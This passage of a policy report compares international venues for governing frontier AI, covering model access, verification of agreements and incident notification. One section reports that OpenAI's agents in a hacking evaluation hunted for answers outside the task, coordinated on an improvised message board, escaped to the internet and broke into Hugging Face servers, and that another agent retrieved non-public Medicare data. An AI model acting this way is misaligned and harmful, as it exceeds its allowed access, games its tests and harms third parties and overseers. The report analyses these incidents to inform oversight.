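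CAISSI can partly make up for its small size by working with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre. Such partnerships make the work less independent, since Meta, which builds frontier models, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

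| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models | Basis for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus computing | Before and after release | Agreements with developers |
| CAISSI (US) | Small, with no permanent head | $10 million a year | Before and after release | Voluntary framework |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand access to models on the EU market | AI Act |
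| The Panel | 40 members, helped by the UN secretariat | UN's existing resources and donations | None | Mandate covers published research |
| WAICO | Not yet operating in November 2026 | Unclear when members signed | None so far | No known duty on members to give access |

### Access by agreement and access by law

Voluntary access is quick to arrange, and a company may speak more freely to evaluators who cannot fine it. But the company can delay or refuse, and it has the most reason to do so when a bad result would hold up a launch. Most of the developers that promised early access at Bletchley were slow to give it. The American framework for testing frontier models is voluntary too. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Other governments therefore cannot tell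 how much the companies have agreed to show.

The EU has the clearest legal power. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's documents and, if those leave questions open, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for the source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers took effect in August 2026.

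The EU AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU and excludes research and testing before that point. It largely doesn't cover a developer that uses a model only inside its own offices in California. China also compels access by requiring many public chatbots to pass a government security assessment before launch, but that assessment deals largely with political content.

No body in the table has both AISI's technical resources and the AI Office's legal powers. The AI Office could come closest by hiring more evaluators or appointing institutes that already have them. Britain could pass a law giving AISI similar powers, but the American companies could respond by withholding their models from Britain, which is a fairly small market.

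### The suspension of June 2026

Even a developer willing to give foreigners access to its models cannot guarantee it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a limited group. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both versions for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

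Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reported that the US directive to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the problems minor and already known, and said that other public models had the same capability. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials themselves had found ways around the safeguards.

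By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. The department never explained why it had imposed the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. As worded, the order covered British evaluators, although it is unclear whether AISI lost access. It would also have covered almost everyone at a UN agency. No contract with Anthropic could have exempted them, so a foreign evaluator needs permission from the developer's government as well as from the developer.

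The episode is weaker evidence against international testing than it seems. The order lasted less than three weeks and was a hurried response to a problem with customers' access. A government that wanted foreign experts to examine its companies' models could write an exception for them into its export rules. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and outsiders could not judge because the government withheld its evidence. A body of such experts that both sides trusted could have examined the evidence and said who was right.

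### Three kinds of secret

Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. A developer's weights and training methods may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and a rival that copied them could skip much of the work. An evaluator could learn a great deal about them by inspecting training records, though little by only asking questions.

Other information is dangerous in itself. A report proving that a model can help with a pathogen may have to describe that help. The test questions also need to stay secret, even from the developer, so Harack wants a system that protects the secrets of both the developer and the tester.

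National security is the hardest problem to solve with a contract. A foreign inspector in a data centre might see which computers the host country's armed forces use, and a cyber test might uncover a flaw in the software that runs its power stations. Governments would not want all 193 UN members to read those findings.

Concerns about secrecy are a reason not to share everything with every member, but a universal body does not have to do that. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already inspect nuclear and chemical plants, respectively, in countries that distrust each other.

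### How nuclear and chemical inspectors keep secrets

The IAEA's safeguards agreements oblige it to protect commercial and industrial secrets it learns during inspections. Member governments receive its conclusions about a country but not the detailed records of each plant. A country can also reject an individual inspector. Under the stricter rules that many states have accepted since 1997, a country can arrange "managed access", for example by covering sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there. Iran has nonetheless repeatedly accused the agency of letting Iranian secrets reach hostile governments.

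The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality requires the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to ask only for the information it needs and to grade that information by sensitivity. Staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and a special commission settles disputes over leaks. Inspectors can also set their analysis equipment to show only whether a sample contains chemicals from an agreed list, which keeps the company's other ingredients hidden.

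Nuclear warheads pose a more extreme version of the problem, because even their radiation can reveal their design. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices called information barriers. An instrument measures a closed container, compares the result with an agreed threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway later built one together. No treaty has relied on such a device, partly because the host fears that it will leak the measurements and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green.

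The secrecy agreements, graded files and right to reject inspectors could apply to AI with few changes. The information barrier may work even better for AI than for warheads, because a test of a model is already a computation and can be written to return only "pass" or "fail". According to Harack, both sides can read the code line by line to confirm that it stores nothing else, but they can't check a human inspector's memory this way.

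Other nuclear methods transfer badly to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's tools with AI's needs one by one. Much of the agency's work is accounting, in which inspectors weigh uranium to check that none is missing. That method would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the originals stay in place. Inspectors also know which materials to look for, such as plutonium, but governments have not agreed on which test result makes a model dangerous.

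### Counting chips and checking what they did

Two long studies from 2025 look for something in AI that inspectors *can* count, and both settle on advanced chips. Baker and colleagues, mostly at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, consider rules on any project that uses thousands of such chips for several months. For example, two governments might agree that no company may widely deploy a frontier model until it has passed tests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would declare their large data centres and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four claims:

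1. The developers really trained and ran the models they declared, in the way they declared.
2. Those models meet the agreed rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

The researchers describe six largely independent "layers" for checking these claims. Security features built into the chips could record what the chips do. Devices on the network cables could record what the chips send each other, and sensors could compare a data centre's power use with its declared activity. The other three layers are protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

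Several layers of verification are much better than one. If each layer catches a given violation with probability *p*, then *k* independent layers catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Three layers with a hypothetical 60% chance each would catch it about 94% of the time. But a cheat would target whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the system is only as good as its weakest part. If only one 60% layer could find hidden data centres, a cheat who hid one would still have only a 60% chance of being caught, even if three layers covered every other violation.

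The layers that rely on people could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, because a violation might need only a few loyal accomplices. Evading the technical layers will probably remain possible until engineers solve many problems. Chips with the right security features might have to replace those already in use, and a government would need to trust the companies that made them. The study is a working paper that has not had formal peer review.

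*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how a developer could prove what its chips did without revealing its secrets, for example if the US government wanted to check a Chinese company's training run.

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the company's data centre and then monitor its hardware.
2. As the training runs, the hardware produces *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that fix exactly what the data were without disclosing them.
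3. The company sends the encrypted data to a second data centre, probably in a neutral country, which both governments help to secure.
4. Computers there check the data against the commitments, so the company cannot substitute a more innocent version.
5. The American tests run on the data. Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both see the result.
6. The neutral centre deletes the data.

Some leading chips can already produce the commitments through a feature called confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried a small version of this kind of exchange, in which each party kept its data private. Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use the method widely now for ordinary commercial models. But he would not rely on it against the American or Chinese intelligence services, and Baker and colleagues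 also expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

The alternative is to put new recording devices on the network, outside the chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these in as little as several months of focused effort, although the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are uncertain. New features inside chips would take years. Their ratings of different agreements depend heavily on preparation.

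| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI work in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

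The "yes" for regulating data centres depends heavily on the neutral centre, and the researchers know of no public solution to its security problems. Choosing its location could be just as difficult. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. It might also refuse to let model weights leave the country, and then the tests would have to take place in the United States, at a facility China would have to trust.

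The method is also harder to apply to agents that use the internet, because data can enter and leave without a complete record. These agents are among the more likely sources of a loss-of-control incident.

Neither proposal does much about a copied model running on a handful of chips. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude such small uses, partly to avoid searches of ordinary computers. They expect dangerous capabilities to become cheaper over time and see verifying the largest projects as a way to gain time to build defences. That aim is reasonable, but verification may not gain much time if open-weight models catch up within months.

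Verifying AI agreements will take more political will as well as more engineering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explicitly assumes strong political support for cooperation. Harack and colleagues likewise say that AI work will stay largely unverifiable unless governments decide to build the tools. Governments are unlikely to pay for these tools before they want an agreement, yet they may refuse an agreement because the tools do not exist. Publicly funded trials would be a fairly cheap way to solve this problem.

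### Could the UN acquire the capacity?

Sceptics say the UN will never be able to examine frontier models. It is short of money, the Panel can only review other people's research, and developers can pay experts far more than the UN does. Even a sympathetic study, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), lists how to get strong technical expertise into an international AI body among the questions that need more work.

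The UN's defenders can answer that most of the technical experts do not have to work for the UN. The OPCW relies on a network of national laboratories that must keep passing its proficiency tests. To analyse a sample from a suspected attack, it sends coded portions to at least two of them and compares the results. A UN office could commission AISI and institutes in, say, Singapore and China to test the same model in the same way. No single government would control the result, and the office would need only enough experts to choose the tests and spot careless work.

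In the 1990s, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq depended on staff and equipment lent by governments, and the United States used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi leadership. In 1999 the Security Council replaced the inspectorate with one whose staff were UN employees. Any AI office would also be suspected of spying if most of its evaluators still worked for the US or Chinese government.

A permanent technical agency would deal with that better but take longer to set up. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and inspections began only in 1997. The agency would be affordable. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards, which is about twice AISI's budget and a small fraction of what companies spend on training models.

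The UN therefore lacks the capacity now, as the sceptics say, but they are wrong that it could never acquire it. Access is the greater difficulty. Even an agency with excellent engineers would need a legal right to enter American or Chinese data centres, which only those two governments can grant. Both already grant OPCW inspectors a similar right to enter their chemical plants. Harack and colleagues suggest that states under inspection will probably prefer an indirect system like the one in aviation, in which outsiders check only the national regulator. They take no position on whether an international institution should be in charge.

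The UN could begin by testing open-weight models, which evaluators can download without asking a developer or a government. The General Assembly would have to give the job to a new office or widen the Panel's mandate. Commissioned institutes could then test each major open-weight release for biological and cyber capabilities and send the dangerous details only to the governments and companies able to act on them. The tests would usually finish too late to prevent the release, but health ministries and hospitals would learn sooner what they had to prepare for.

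## Which venue can carry which measure

The UN could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but most other measures need the consent of particular governments. A venue may be able to carry one measure but not another, depending on whether it includes the necessary states, whether it can bind them, whether anyone can check that they comply, and whether it can act before the danger has spread.

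### What five measures need

1. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons work. Every state has to take part, because an attacker can choose where to work. Each must make the conduct a crime, and someone has to check that the law exists and that the police can enforce it.
2. Common pre-release tests. The United States and China are indispensable, since only they can order most frontier developers to wait for a result. Evaluators need access to the model and have to finish in the weeks before launch.
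3. Incident notification. The developer's government has to be inside, and so does any government whose networks the model might reach. A warning is most useful in the first hours or days.
4. Controls on chips or model weights. Chip controls need only the few countries whose companies supply the chips and the machines that make them. Controls on weights need both the United States and China, because developers in either country could publish them.
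5. A verified limit or pause on frontier training. The United States and China must both accept it, and eventually so must any country with enough chips for a frontier training run. It needs far more checking than the other four, by methods that engineers have mostly not finished building.

The table gives the most each venue could probably do, or the main obstacle it would face. No supplier regime for AI exists yet, so the last row describes a possible one.

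| Venue | Biological weapons ban | Common tests | Incident notification | Chip or weight controls | Verified training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, Panel and Dialogue | Could produce a treaty, over years | Could commission tests of published models | Could produce a treaty and a contact list | Few suppliers would follow it | Cannot check |
| Security Council | Can bind every state; weak checks | Could order states to test; has no testers | Can order every state to report | Likely veto | Only if the US and China agree first |
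| WAICO | Members only | Could test Chinese open-weight models | Members only | Only China has much to withhold | US outside |
| AI summits | Declaration | Promises from companies | Promises from companies | Declaration | Declaration |
| G7 and safety institutes | Members only | Good methods; cannot compel; China outside | Allies only | Some chip suppliers | China outside |
| US–China dialogue | Two states only | Both can compel developers; no shared test | Fast between the two; others hear nothing | Possible for weights, not chips | The right states; cannot yet check |
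| Supplier regime | Can deny laboratory goods | Could list models that fail | Shares refusals, not incidents | Strong for chips; needs China for weights | Could withhold chips from violators |

### The difficult entries

The Security Council could extend the biological ban to every state at once, but it would have to rely mostly on governments' own reports to learn which states were complying. That is tolerable because the ban is aimed at criminals whom most governments want to catch. A government might lack the money to enforce its law, but it would have little reason to lie about having one. The safety institutes could also warn when a model begins to give real help with pathogens, so that police and laboratory suppliers know when to check more closely.

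The safety institutes have the methods for common tests, and the US and Chinese governments have the power to make companies delay a release. The institutes could write a test for each government to apply to its own developers. Neither government could be sure that the other's evaluators had been honest about a closed model. With an open-weight model, either government could download the published version and repeat the test, so a false result would be easy to expose, but only after the release.

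The chip controls are the strongest entry in the table, but they make the training limit harder to agree on. After the United States tightened them in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later that month. China is unlikely to let inspectors into data centres that the United States is trying to keep short of chips.

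Export licences might offer a way round this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the United States still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China under licence. The United States could in principle license more on condition that the buyer declares the data centre and accepts monitoring there. China would get chips it wants, and both governments would get some practice in verification.

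The training limit itself is a long way off. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they both thought it was positive to have at least minimal safeguards, but when asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions their understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. A training limit would need a precise text, probably with a figure for computing power.

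### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show what incident notification would have to achieve. In the larger one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing models on 898 hacking tasks, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere and exchanged notes on a message board they had improvised inside a server for software packages. Flaws in the same server let them reach the internet.

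They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions. Using leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws, they ran code on dozens of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

In the smaller incident, a single OpenAI agent was asked to research medical spending. It entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

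| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | A team inside OpenAI |
| 19 June | An agent enters the Medicare portal | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board; they let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
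| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part | The public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | OpenAI; the agency reads the email next day |
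| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | Services Australia and a signals intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | Senior ministers' offices |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It learned almost by accident that it was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

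In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to Australia. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thinks it is better to warn with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own.

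### What each venue could have changed

The UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The delegates could not have reacted to something that OpenAI's own leaders did not yet understand. Neither could the 29 governments that signed WAICO's treaty on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the attack.

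Common pre-release tests, as governments usually describe them, would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It escaped during a safety test, so any standard for testing dangerous skills needs rules for containing the model during the test. The safety institutes could write those rules, since they run similar tests. The rules might require developers to cut off outside networks completely and to stop a run as soon as an agent breaks out, a step OpenAI's staff decided against on 27 June.

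Even if the US–China channel had existed by then, it would not have warned anyone, because Hugging Face is mainly an American company and Australia is not part of the channel. Washington might also have had nothing to pass on, since no US law obliged OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

The European Union does have such a duty. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two for the most severe, Fortune reported. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about another incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when. Under the same deadlines in Australia, running from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 14 or 27 August, two to four weeks sooner than it did but still at least 56 days after the breach. A reporting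 deadline has no effect until the company notices what its agents have done, so a duty to monitor them would have saved more time.

National law could impose both duties. On 10 November Albanese's government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so a reporting duty is likely but not certain. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

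An international agreement could most easily have saved the last nine days. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a treaty on early notification. It requires a country where such an accident happens to warn the countries it might affect, directly or through the IAEA, and contact points must be available at all hours. Under a similar arrangement for AI, OpenAI's warning would have gone to an official on duty.

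The case for a universal venue is strongest for this measure, because nobody knows in advance whose systems an agent will enter. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. The United States and China could start with their own channel and later open it to other countries, as long as their definition of an incident covered something as small as the Medicare breach.

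Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to investigate either. The research groups METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request, according to Fortune (2026), but their review covered only 7 to 13 July and left out the warnings of May and June. In aviation, ICAO's rules put the country where a crash happens in charge of the investigation and entitle the country that built the aircraft to take part. Under a similar rule, Australia could have investigated the Medicare breach with American help.

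### Four arms control treaties

Arms control history offers some evidence about which combinations of venues work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958 and got stuck on underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered no more than three. In July 1963 the three governments left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in under two weeks. More than 100 other states had signed by the end of the year.

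Their success suggests that rivals can agree quickly on a ban if each can see violations for itself. In AI, publication is the easiest act to see. If the United States and China agreed that no developer may publish a model that gives serious help with a cyber attack, either could download a suspicious model and test it. A training run in a closed data centre is harder to see, as an underground explosion is. Holdouts would do more damage to a ban on publication than they did to the 1963 treaty. France and China refused to sign the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years, but their tests did not undo the restraint of the others, whereas a single developer that published a dangerous model would make it available to everyone.

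The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts to an 18-nation committee in Geneva in 1967. Other countries then bargained for additions, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. The United States and China could use the same sequence for a rule they want others to follow, such as one to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

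The sequence fits a training limit less well. The treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons and asked mainly other countries for restraint, while a training limit would first restrict American and Chinese companies. Other governments will also remember that the nuclear powers still have their arsenals, so they may ask for money or access to AI before they sign, instead of accepting another promise.

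The Biological Weapons Convention took much the same route. Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts in 1971, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty that December. But the convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another of a violation can only consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

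An agreement between the leading powers can fail, even with UN support, if nobody checks compliance. This risk is serious for any limit on frontier training, because a government could break the limit in secret. It is smaller for a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons work by criminals, because the government would be enforcing the ban rather than hiding its own violation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that a universal body can inspect private industry in rival countries. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for it by exchanging data on their stockpiles and visiting each other's sites. Chemical companies helped design and rehearse the inspections. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. But the system has gaps. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in the convention's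 first 25 years no member used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another.

The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention is too optimistic for AI in two ways. The convention's inspectors had an agreed list of chemicals to look for, and most armies had lost interest in poison gas by the time governments signed, whereas governments are becoming more interested in frontier AI. It also took 17 years to get from the first working group in 1980 to the first inspections in 1997. At the same pace, work that began in 2026 would lead to the first AI inspections in 2043.

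### Dividing the work

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the earliest plans for dividing up the work. They listed eight tasks that governments might need to carry out internationally, from safety research to controls on chips, and grouped them under four possible bodies. They left open whether these should be new organisations or additions to existing ones.

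| Proposed body | Its work | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | The Panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | None, though the safety institutes share test methods |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | WAICO, in part |
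| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers models and computing power for safety work | None |

The main advantage of this division is that a dispute in one body need not stop work in the others. The Panel has kept working even though the US government rejects any UN role in making rules. Bengio, one of the co-authors, now co-chairs the Panel. Several other co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which had an interest in how strict such bodies would be.

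Ho and colleagues judged that standards alone would not deal with rivalry between states, so they looked to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. They expected monitoring across major political divides to be very difficult, though they thought the great powers might share an interest in safety. No international body has since taken on either job. Their paper does not list incident notification separately, though it is the measure Washington and Beijing have come closest to adopting.

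Dividing the work among venues weakens one incentive for countries to accept rules. In their proposal, Ho and colleagues tentatively suggested that access to advanced AI could persuade countries to join a system of rules. That works only if the access and the rules come from the same body or from two closely linked ones. WAICO offers access without safety conditions, so a country can take the training places and the models and ignore any standards that another venue writes.

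### One body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for an answer in the history of other international regimes. A central organisation would have more political authority than many small ones and would save governments the expense of attending them all. The saving matters most to small states. In 2027, for example, a foreign ministry with two or three people working on technology will have to prepare for the Global Dialogue in New York in May and the AI summit in Geneva in June, as well as any WAICO meetings.

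A central body may be slow and brittle, and strict rules tend to keep countries out. The World Trade Organization, which centralises most trade rules, has proved brittle. The United States blocked new appointments to the organization's appeals body, which stopped functioning in December 2019, and every other member lost a means of enforcing the rules. Cihon and colleagues also warned that a badly designed central body could leave governments worse off than many separate ones would. For the time being, they recommended watching whether existing efforts organise themselves or fall short. They wrote before frontier models became a security problem, so their argument covers AI in general.

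Voting rules could make a central body less likely to deadlock. Forethought describes how Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States helped to set up in the 1960s, decided important matters. The United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% after 60 days. A body that keeps a list of dangerous models could similarly require American and Chinese consent plus some support from other members, and require less of that support if a decision takes too long. Either the United States or China could still block a decision.

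The strongest objection to having many venues is that governments can choose the weakest, a practice known as forum shopping. American conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits this description. The administration declined to back the G7 testing group, stayed out of the Paris Call and rejected a UN role, while keeping a channel to Beijing that sets no limits. China's does too, since Beijing praises the UN as the main channel but has not asked it to limit frontier models.

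Changing venues can also produce stronger rules. In 1996 Canada took the campaign against landmines out of a UN negotiation where any country could block a ban, and 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa the following year. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. A ban that most countries want can do some good without those three, but limits on frontier AI would miss nearly all the developers if the United States and China did not join.

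Governments could reduce the harm from forum shopping without merging the venues. If every venue used the same definition of a serious incident and the same test for dangerous models, a country that switched venues would at least face the same threshold. The safety institutes could write the test, and the Panel could review the evidence behind it.
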